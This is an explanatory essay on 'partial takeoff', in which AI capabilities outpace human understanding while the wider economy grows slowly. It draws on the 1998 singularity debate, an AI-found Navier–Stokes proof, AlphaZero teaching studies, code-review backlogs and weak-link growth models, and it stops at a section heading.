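# Partial takeoff: when some technologies outrun human understanding and the economy does not keep pace

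## What is a partial takeoff, and where does the idea come from?

A partial takeoff is a scenario in which a few technologies advance faster than people can follow, while the rest of the economy still moves at the speed of human staff, institutions and physical construction. Suppose AI systems search the control software of a country's power stations, find several thousand flaws over a weekend, and write a repair for each one. Engineers at the power companies cannot read that much code, so they test the repairs a few at a time and install them during planned shutdowns. Finding flaws now takes days instead of years, but repairs take as long as ever to reach the power stations, which produce no more electricity than before. This example is invented, and it leaves open whether something similar caused the outages of November 2026.

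A takeoff is a period in which AI or another technology begins to improve much faster than before, partly by speeding up its own development. The usual example is AI that helps design better AI. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured the speed of an AI takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

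A partial takeoff is an acceleration that stays within some technologies or sectors while the rest of the economy continues at roughly its old pace. In a full takeoff, the acceleration spreads to nearly all production, including physical work and research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a full takeoff might happen. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once AI cognitive labour rivals human cognitive labour, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now. That could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, and then an explosive expansion of industry. In a partial takeoff, this industrial expansion does not follow, or not for a long time.

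"Partial" describes how far a takeoff spreads, not how quickly it happens. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. To double in four years, the whole world economy would have to grow about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition is a full one.

### Three speeds

A technology's capabilities, people's understanding of it and economic output can all change at different rates. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact, and notes that either could outpace the other. Capabilities would outpace impact if regulation, safety concerns or other bottlenecks kept advanced AI out of most workplaces and eased only over decades.

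AI can also accelerate without much help from the wider economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this case with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps to improve the algorithms behind AI, and broad capability raises economic output. The model works with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration in algorithms sustains itself, with no extra staff or computing power, when

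(direct effect of better algorithms on further discoveries) + (effect of better algorithms on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on further discoveries) > 1.

If a 1% improvement in algorithms raised the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly and by another 0.7% through more capable AI, the total would be 1.1% and progress would speed up by itself. Broad capability is not part of this sum, so it could lag if, for example, data for learning practical work were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. They think a real acceleration of this kind might cover mathematics and much of coding, where results are easy to check, and might later spread to other work.

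Their rough calibration suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself. It would if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. AI progress can still accelerate below that threshold, as long as companies keep adding chips and researchers.

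Many AI researchers already expected a long delay between capability and economic use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates themselves deserve little weight, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023 and the wording of such questions can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. But the 69-year gap between them is much too large to result from that wording effect alone.

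The speed of human understanding is the hardest of the three to measure, because understanding includes knowing how a system works, why its results are correct, and what will happen when many people use it. On the last of these, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) opens with the judgement that AI is advancing faster than our ability to understand its economic consequences.

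The three speeds together separate a partial takeoff from the alternatives:

| Scenario | Leading technologies | Human understanding of them | Output of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial takeoff | Improve much faster than before | Falls behind | Grows at roughly its old pace |
| Full takeoff | Improve much faster than before | Probably falls behind | Grows much faster than before |
| Uniformly gradual progress | Improve steadily | Roughly keeps up | Grows steadily |
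| Stagnation | Barely improve | Has time to catch up | Grows slowly or not at all |

Output figures can show whether a full takeoff has begun, but they cannot distinguish a partial takeoff from gradual progress, because growth looks ordinary in both. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators for signs of a full takeoff and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Seven of the twelve, including the growth of output and of labour productivity, are within their normal range. The strongest signs of change are in the share of income that goes to capital and the share of companies' assets made up of software and research, but both were rising long before the current AI boom.

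Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, reads the recent data more optimistically. He estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). That may be the start of faster growth, but it is one year's figure for one country. Davidson marks the start of a takeoff in economic impact at 5% annual growth in world output, and its end at 20%.

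### The 1998 discussion of the singularity

The idea that some technologies could advance rapidly while most of the world continues at its old pace is older than modern AI. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the technological singularity. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to criticise the concept. Thirteen did, and Hanson published their comments with Vinge's replies as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

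The opening comment came from Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, who expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. In physics, resistance such as friction can stop a quantity from growing to infinity. Benford thought every singularity would meet a "resistive term" of this sort because nothing works perfectly. Glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to pull away. If a group did move beyond view, it would still need supplies, and protection from the people it had left behind. It would also have to deal with everyone else to command physical power.

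Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but thought the superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the "stay-behinds". Their disagreement is about how large a group must be to supply itself. Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, guessed that the smallest group able to go on developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. For now, Benford's position is the stronger one, since AI runs on chips, electricity and buildings that ordinary industries supply. Benford also suggested that most people would barely notice the breakaway. That is harder to accept, because although it fits a group that departs, a fast-moving technology may be in use in the banks and power stations everyone relies on.

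The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule, arrived without superintelligence. He expected progress to be very fast by the standards of the day, but he did not expect a singularity. People would still have to design every complex machine and medical instrument, and it would take several years before nanotechnology was used to make most things. Vinge agreed that there would be no singularity but was more pessimistic about progress, which he expected to level off as tools and design problems grew too complex.

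By contrast, Bostrom thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce a singularity, because important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. He also believed that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. On this view, a partial takeoff is possible but probably short, and it ends when machines take over the design work.

Max More, a philosopher and prominent advocate of technological enhancement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that even a superintelligence would speed up the whole economy only by a fraction. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change anything in the physical world, so it would work mostly at the pace of slower organisations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because companies first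 had to reorganise their work around them.

More's argument is strongest for one superintelligence or a handful of them, and More said the effect would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed people. Companies can now run AI systems in very large numbers, which weakens that part of the case, but the systems still depend on slower organisations. Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, came closest to describing a partial takeoff outright. Chislenko predicted periods of ever faster growth in many areas, rather than a single turning point, and said this growth would keep running ahead of what unaided people could analyse or take part in.

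### Hanson's breadth condition

These arguments were mostly informal. A few months before the discussion, Hanson (1998) had asked more precisely, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, what a technology must do to move the whole economy into very fast growth.

The argument starts by ranking all the investment projects possible at a given time from most to least profitable. Savers fund the best projects first and stop when the next one would return less than they demand. The return they demand depends mainly on human impatience, which Hanson put at about 3% a year. Hanson added the growth rate of consumption per person, because people who expect to be richer later want more compensation for waiting. With consumption growing at 2% a year, the required return is 5%. By Hanson's estimates it was 3% in 1750, so two and a half centuries of new technology raised it by only two percentage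 points. Over the same period, the share of capital used to make more capital rose from 7% to 34%. Hanson inferred these figures from growth rates.

A technology that makes a few projects hugely profitable might seem certain to raise growth. Hanson's answer is that hardly anyone owns the right to a project far in advance. Investors who see a valuable opportunity coming race to be first. They start earlier and spend more, until the return they can expect has fallen to the market rate. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many attractive investments, for example, but only after an open contest in which its rivals had also spent heavily for the same prize. The race uses up the extra profit. (This requires investors to see the opportunity coming, so a complete surprise could pay well for a while.)

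Growth therefore depends much less on the best projects than on the worst one that anyone still undertakes. If the return on that project rises, many others become worth funding too. But the worst project could be almost anything, anywhere in the economy, and a technology can improve it reliably only by improving nearly all forms of capital. Hanson's model expresses the balance between savers and projects as

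A = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s),

where A is the total return on the worst project, including benefits to other people, and s is the share of capital that makes more capital. The other terms are impatience (p), population growth (n), aversion to risk (a) and the fraction of the return that investors keep for themselves (i). For 1995 Hanson used p = 3%, n = 1.4%, a = 1, i = 0.5 and s = 0.34, which gives A = 1.6% / 0.16 = 10%. Investors keep half of this, the required 5%. The economy grows by 0.34 × 10% = 3.4%, or 2% per person after population growth.

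As s approaches i/a, the denominator approaches zero and A can become very large. This is the fast mode, in which human impatience no longer holds growth down. It requires projects so good that even the worst pays an enormous return, and investment must on balance benefit people other than the investors. Hanson thought the accumulation of all new technologies might bring this about by around 2150, but could not see how a single one would do it quickly. The date is uncertain because it relies on extending a trend in savings by a century and a half, and the value of i was also a guess. The argument that fast growth requires a broad range of technologies does not depend on the date or on the value of i.

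A narrow technology is also limited by bottlenecks, the essential inputs that economists now call weak links. Hanson argued that if generating electricity became almost free, the economy would gain little in the short term, because most of the price consumers pay is for transporting it. Cheap computers likewise did little to cut the cost of training people who understood both computers and the work the computers were meant to help with.

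Hanson later used the same reasoning to identify a technology that could pass. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output. Machines that could replace human labour would have a larger effect, because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries and labour indirectly accounts for much of the rest. If machines could do most important mental tasks as well as people, Hanson expected the economy to double in months or less. AI does not meet that condition if it writes software and proves theorems while people still build houses, nurse patients and approve medicines.

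## How can a technology outrun human understanding and still be used?

A technology outruns human understanding when nobody can follow what it does. Most people cannot explain how their phone works, but this causes no trouble because engineers can. A technology can become impossible for anyone to follow in three ways: it may act before anyone can react (speed), produce more than anyone can read (volume), or produce things that people can read without understanding why they work (opacity).

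The imagined power-station repairs were a problem mainly because an engineer could have read any one of them, but not several thousand. They would also have been opaque if they had relied on reasoning the engineers could not follow, and speed would have become a problem if the AI had installed them by itself within minutes. Each problem needs its own remedy. Hiring more engineers reduces a backlog but does not help anyone react within a millisecond. A compulsory delay gives people time to react, but may not be enough to make an opaque result clear.

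Speed is the most familiar of these problems and is often harmless. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, faster than a driver could react. Drivers accept this because engineers decided in advance when it should inflate, tested it, and can examine it after a crash. People can supervise a fast system before and after it acts, as long as its designers foresaw the situations in which it would operate. Those situations are harder to foresee when many fast systems react to one another, as in high-frequency trading.

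### Verification without understanding

A result that people don't understand can be safe to rely on if they have a way to check it. For example, anyone can test whether a combination opens a lock without knowing how it was worked out. A similar case arose in mathematics in September 2026.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a breakdown, called a singularity, can occur in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force, while the fluid's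 energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. The company set groups of AI agents, copies of a model that work independently with tools, to try both possible answers. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved more agents over to them, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. A person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 years to read it all, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

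People can rely on a proof without understanding how AI agents found it, because its correctness does not depend on how it was found. OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof as a 166-page paper together with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks the steps one at a time and rejects the proof if any fails. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that such formal proofs were extremely tedious to write until very recently. Another AI model wrote this one in 17 hours. Anyone can run the check, so mathematicians do not have to take the company's word, which The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* considers the most important part of the release. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but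 they only need to read the definitions and the final statement to do so.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that a company might solve Navier–Stokes with enormous computing power, keep the process private and add almost nothing to mathematics. Two weeks after the announcement, the mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas connect to other work.

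Poor writing may explain part of this. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working towards the same problem with the help of AI, published a proof about the simpler equations without viscosity at the same time. According to Scientific American, they had also checked it in Lean. Buckmaster told NPR that their proof was rushed and not very well written either, though its introduction contains the key ideas. So a correct proof can be hard to read even when people have been closely involved in it. Two weeks is also a short time to absorb 166 pages of new mathematics. These comments are evidence of a delay, which better explanations might shorten.

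But a delay matters more when results arrive in quick succession. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes how AI systems settled one decades-old conjecture after another in July 2026. One model proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour. Another disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and Tao then set out to understand the result. If experts need weeks or months to absorb each proof, a backlog of poorly understood proofs builds up. OpenAI has set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and spread new results, but the group's job does not include advising the company on the pace of its mathematical work.

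What people lose in the meantime depends on what they wanted from the proof. Buckmaster hoped that understanding the equations more deeply would lead to new tools for studying complicated flows, and in time to better models of turbulence and the lift on aircraft wings. Knowing that a singularity exists does not provide those tools.

Checking is also usually weaker outside mathematics. A Lean proof covers every case of its theorem, but a test of a power station repair covers only the situations the testers thought of. To judge how the repair will perform in other situations, engineers need some understanding of why it works. Many technologies will therefore be usable without much understanding, but with less assurance than a proof would give.

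### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers met this problem earlier, in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. A process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many calculations, done too fast, for any person or group to follow in practice.

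Humphreys was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulations raised few if any new philosophical problems. Their view has some support, since scientists have long relied on work that no single person understands, but in a large collaboration somebody normally understands each part. Humphreys argued that simulation hides some of the steps between theory and result from everyone. People then face what he called the "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

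How opaque a result is depends on which elements are relevant. In a weather simulation, all the calculations are relevant because they are the reason for believing the forecast. The 2.7 million messages behind the Navier–Stokes proof are not, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on them. The steps of the proof are relevant, and in September they were opaque to most mathematicians, but they are not essentially opaque, since a person can read any of them. Iñaki San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits a proof that experts may come to understand one section at a time.

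Humphreys defined opacity by what a person knows about the elements of a process. Mathematicians also want to know which idea makes an argument work and where else it might apply, and a reader could confirm all 166 pages line by line without learning either. Gómez-Serrano's complaint is about this lack of insight. Humphreys also observed that as long as people have to use the results of automated science, its representations must suit both machines and human readers. OpenAI in effect produced one document for machines and another for people, and the one for machines turned out much better.

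### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Opacity can sometimes be reduced, and some of the best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all been world champions.

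AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along inferior lines, and treated each simple pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred line as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They counted a concept as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

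Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a small pawn move, which weakens the opponent's king enough to justify giving up its own queen a few moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and missed the idea.

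All four players improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

With four players and no comparison group, these numbers can show only that such learning is possible. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The players learned from examples because the method doesn't describe concepts in words, and the researchers themselves found it hard to state exactly what the examples of one concept had in common. A player can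 gain a useful instinct this way without being able to explain it.

The gap may be wider in other systems. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different chess model of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play. People might still learn what those layers contain, but probably not by translating it into ideas they already have. Learning from a system also takes time. AlphaZero was public in 2018, seven years before the final version of the teaching study appeared. The rules of chess did not change in those years, but most technologies change while people are studying them.

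### When work arrives faster than people can handle it

Volume is easier to analyse than opacity. Suppose a team can clear μ items a week and λ items arrive in an average week. A new item finds L others in the system on average, counting the one in progress. Each of them takes the team 1/μ of a week, and so does the new item itself. Its average time in the system, W, is therefore

W = (L + 1) / μ.

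When the system is in balance, the average number of items present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so L = λW. Putting this into the first equation gives

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

If the team can clear 100 items a week and 90 arrive, the average time in the system is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. If 99 arrive, it is a full week. A 10% increase in arrivals makes the delay ten times as long because the team cannot use idle time from quiet days to handle the extra work on busy ones.

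Above 100 arrivals a week there is no balance and the formula no longer applies. If 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 in a year. An item that arrives then waits a year. Hiring more people at that point stops the growth but clears the backlog slowly. A team that could handle 210 items a week would reduce the backlog by only 10 a week and would need ten years to clear it.

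The formula for W assumes that items arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times also vary randomly, and that one team works through a single queue in order. Delays are longer if items arrive in bursts and shorter if they arrive at regular intervals. The year-long backlog builds up whenever arrivals stay above capacity, even without this randomness. Both results assume that people keep treating every item the same way. In practice, a team with a growing backlog, whether of software patches waiting for installation or anything else, may skim the work, drop the less urgent items or hand some of it to a machine.

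### A company that doubled its output of code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

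| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase. Comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to adopting the tools and using them heavily. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI.

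Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. Careful review slowed down, as the queue model predicts. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026.

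The backlog did not grow out of control because the company let most of the extra work bypass the queue. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Careful attention per reviewer was therefore nearly fixed, as the model assumes. Automated reviewers handled much of the rest. Based on the shares in the table, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

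Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but both measures are crude. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices that it causes trouble, and neither measure captures outages, slow-growing defects or code that has become hard to maintain. A doubling of submitted changes also does not mean that developers finished twice as much software.

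The figures for reversed changes cannot show whether the developers still understood their code, because code can run well for years even if nobody at the company can explain it. The lack of understanding becomes a problem when someone has to change the code or repair it in an emergency, which the study did not test. Review had also been one way colleagues learned about each other's work, so less review probably means that fewer people know any given part of the product.

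However, reviewers may have read changes they didn't comment on, and even before the surge they approved about half of all pull requests without comment. When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer than on similar changes by the same author in the same month. They were still paying attention, but to a smaller share of the code.

This company was unusually keen on AI and let its engineers spend without limit on it, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines human review in the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the review rate has stayed at about 80% since early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted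 results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", a group whose work shows heavy automation, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Human review seems to be declining mainly where people delegate the most work to AI.

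## Why would the rest of the economy not speed up too?

Even if every company accepted AI-written software without review, people would still have to build houses, drive lorries and look after patients. These tasks are weak links, like the transport of electricity in Hanson's example. Michael Kremer turned the idea into a model of production in 1993, inspired partly by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold and leaked. Better engines or computers could not have made up for the failed seals.

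### A production function with weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the output of an economy as

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and the weight αᵢ reflects how important that task is. Σ means adding up over all tasks. (Jones and Tonetti use a continuous range of tasks, but a plain sum works the same way.) Z covers productivity gains from other sources, such as better products. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

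People or machines can do each task:

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ.

Here Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour assigned to task i, and mᵢ and hᵢ are how much of the task one unit of each can do. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. Firms automate a task, switching it from people to machines, once machines are cheaper.

The importance of σ is easiest to see at σ = 0.5, where both exponents equal −1. With ten equally important tasks, all starting at an output of 1, and Z also set to 1, the formula becomes

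1/Y = 0.1/Y₁ + 0.1/Y₂ + … + 0.1/Y₁₀.

If the output of the first task grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero. The other nine terms still add up to 0.9, so total output Y cannot rise above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the first task stops, its term becomes infinitely large and Y falls to zero, even if the other nine tasks continue unchanged. At any σ below 1, Y still has a ceiling and still falls to zero when one task stops, because the inner exponent is negative. If σ were above 1, the economy could produce without any one task, and unlimited output of a single task would make Y unlimited.

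### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose a group of tasks earns a share s of all income, and AI makes its output infinite while every other task stays the same. In a competitive market, the group's share of income equals its share of the sum in the formula. When its output becomes infinite, its part of the sum disappears and the sum falls to (1 − s) times its old value. Applying the outer exponent shows that total output is now

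(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

times what it was. At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98 and make the country about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. The formula gives these increases in output:

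| Tasks with infinite output | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The gain for software is small at every value of σ shown, but the gain for cognitive work depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti first used σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Charles Jones in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is again 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, which Jones and Tonetti have since adopted. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

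All these figures leave out the workers whom AI would free for other tasks. Suppose for simplicity that labour is the only input and that everyone is equally good at everything. If machines take over a share s of the tasks, the same workforce can concentrate on the remaining 1 − s, and the output of each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Total output is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

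For software at σ = 0.5, the gain doubles from about 2% to 4%. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, it rises from 19% to 78%. The lower figure for cognitive work assumes that half the workforce, measured by pay, adds nothing elsewhere. The higher figure assumes that accountants and programmers become as useful on building sites and in hospitals as the people already there, and have as much equipment. The real gain would be somewhere in between, and retraining would delay it.

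Spread over twenty years, a gain of 19% adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and a gain of 78% adds about 2.9 points. With the usual 2% growth in US income per person, the larger gain would bring growth to about 4.9% a year. That is close to Davidson's 5% threshold for a takeoff in economic impact, though his threshold applies to world output. The weak-link argument is therefore very strong for a takeoff confined to software, but much less decisive once AI can do all cognitive work and people can change occupations easily.

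### When a link breaks

If one of the ten equal tasks loses 90% of its output, with σ still at 0.5, its term in the same formula rises from 0.1 to 1. That makes 1/Y equal to 1.9, so total output falls to 0.53, a loss of 47%. Raising that task's output to infinity instead would have increased total output by only 11%.

| σ | Infinite output of one task in ten | Loss of 90% of one task in ten |
|---|---|---|
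| 0.3 | +5% | −74% |
| 0.5 | +11% | −47% |
| 0.75 | +37% | −28% |

The imbalance depends on σ being low, and at 0.75 the possible gain is larger than the loss. After a sudden failure, σ is probably lower than the long-run estimates, because people have little time to find substitutes. A factory can install its own generators if it has a year to prepare, but not in the first hour of a power cut. But many businesses keep inventories and can make up some of the lost production later, which the formula does not include.

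A failure also has to last a long time to cancel the benefit of a lasting improvement. Losing 47% of output for one day reduces the year's output by about 0.13%. Output would have to stay that low for about twelve weeks to cancel one year of the 11% gain. In the model, the most worrying failures are therefore those that are slow to repair or that damage several links at once.

Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Large benefits arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, whereas damage to one of them can cause great harm immediately. In his example, someone misuses an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

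In an interview with Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), Jones describes a chain of 20 links. If 17 of them become infinitely strong, the chain still depends on the other three, but if any one link breaks, the chain is useless. The chain is stricter than the model, where infinite output of 17 out of 20 equally important tasks would multiply total output by about 2.3 if σ is 0.3. Total output would gain nothing only if σ were zero, as in a true chain. But as with a broken link, completely losing one essential task brings output to zero for any σ below 1.

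Jones at first found the slow growth in his simulations reassuring, because it seemed to give society twenty or thirty years to prepare for dangerous AI as well as for changes in employment. He then realised that the harm could come before the benefits, and told the interviewer he was probably more worried than a year earlier. He also thought Anthropic's Mythos model could already hack as well as the best human hackers.

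This argument is about timing, not how likely an attack is or whether it would succeed. AI may also help defenders strengthen a link before anyone breaks it. A failure does more damage when more activities depend on the broken link, and some slow systems, such as electricity grids, support nearly all activities.

### The Baumol effect

Weak links also explain why a fast-moving sector can have less and less influence on growth. Suppose one of the ten tasks becomes ten times as productive, again at σ = 0.5. Total output rises by 9.9%. A second tenfold improvement adds 1.0%, and a third adds 0.1%. After the first improvement, the task's share of income falls from 10% to about 1%, because its price falls by a larger factor than its use rises.

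The spending moves to the other nine tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending, partly because they must compete for staff. A hospital must pay its nurses enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs, even if each nurse cares for no more patients than before. An economy's growth rate is roughly the average growth of its sectors, weighted by their shares of income, so the fast sector's growth counts for less as its share shrinks.

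Computers follow this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, their share would have risen as they became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti treat the fall as evidence that σ is below 1, and as a possible guide to AI.

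Estimates of how well machines replace labour support a low value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that arrived at an elasticity of 0.3, and other recent work that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ, because firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks as well as by changing how much of each task they do. But all the estimates come from past machines. If AI can take over tasks that earlier machines could not, a low σ will matter less as fewer tasks need people.

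Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the Baumol effect to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. In their model, machines take over a growing set of tasks at a pace fixed in advance, while the productivity of machines and people at any given task stays constant. They considered AI that replaces researchers as well as production workers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the result as showing that automated research could in principle lead to a growth explosion, but sectors that are difficult to improve hold growth back. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) described the limiting tasks as "essential and yet hard to improve." Growth could still explode if AI automates the production of all goods and all ideas.

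Past technologies did not set off such an explosion. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that each of these technologies eventually ran short of easy improvements, and that growth would have slowed without the next one. AI might likewise keep growth at 2% for another few decades. He presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody can observe what would have happened without electricity.

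### Seventy years of automation

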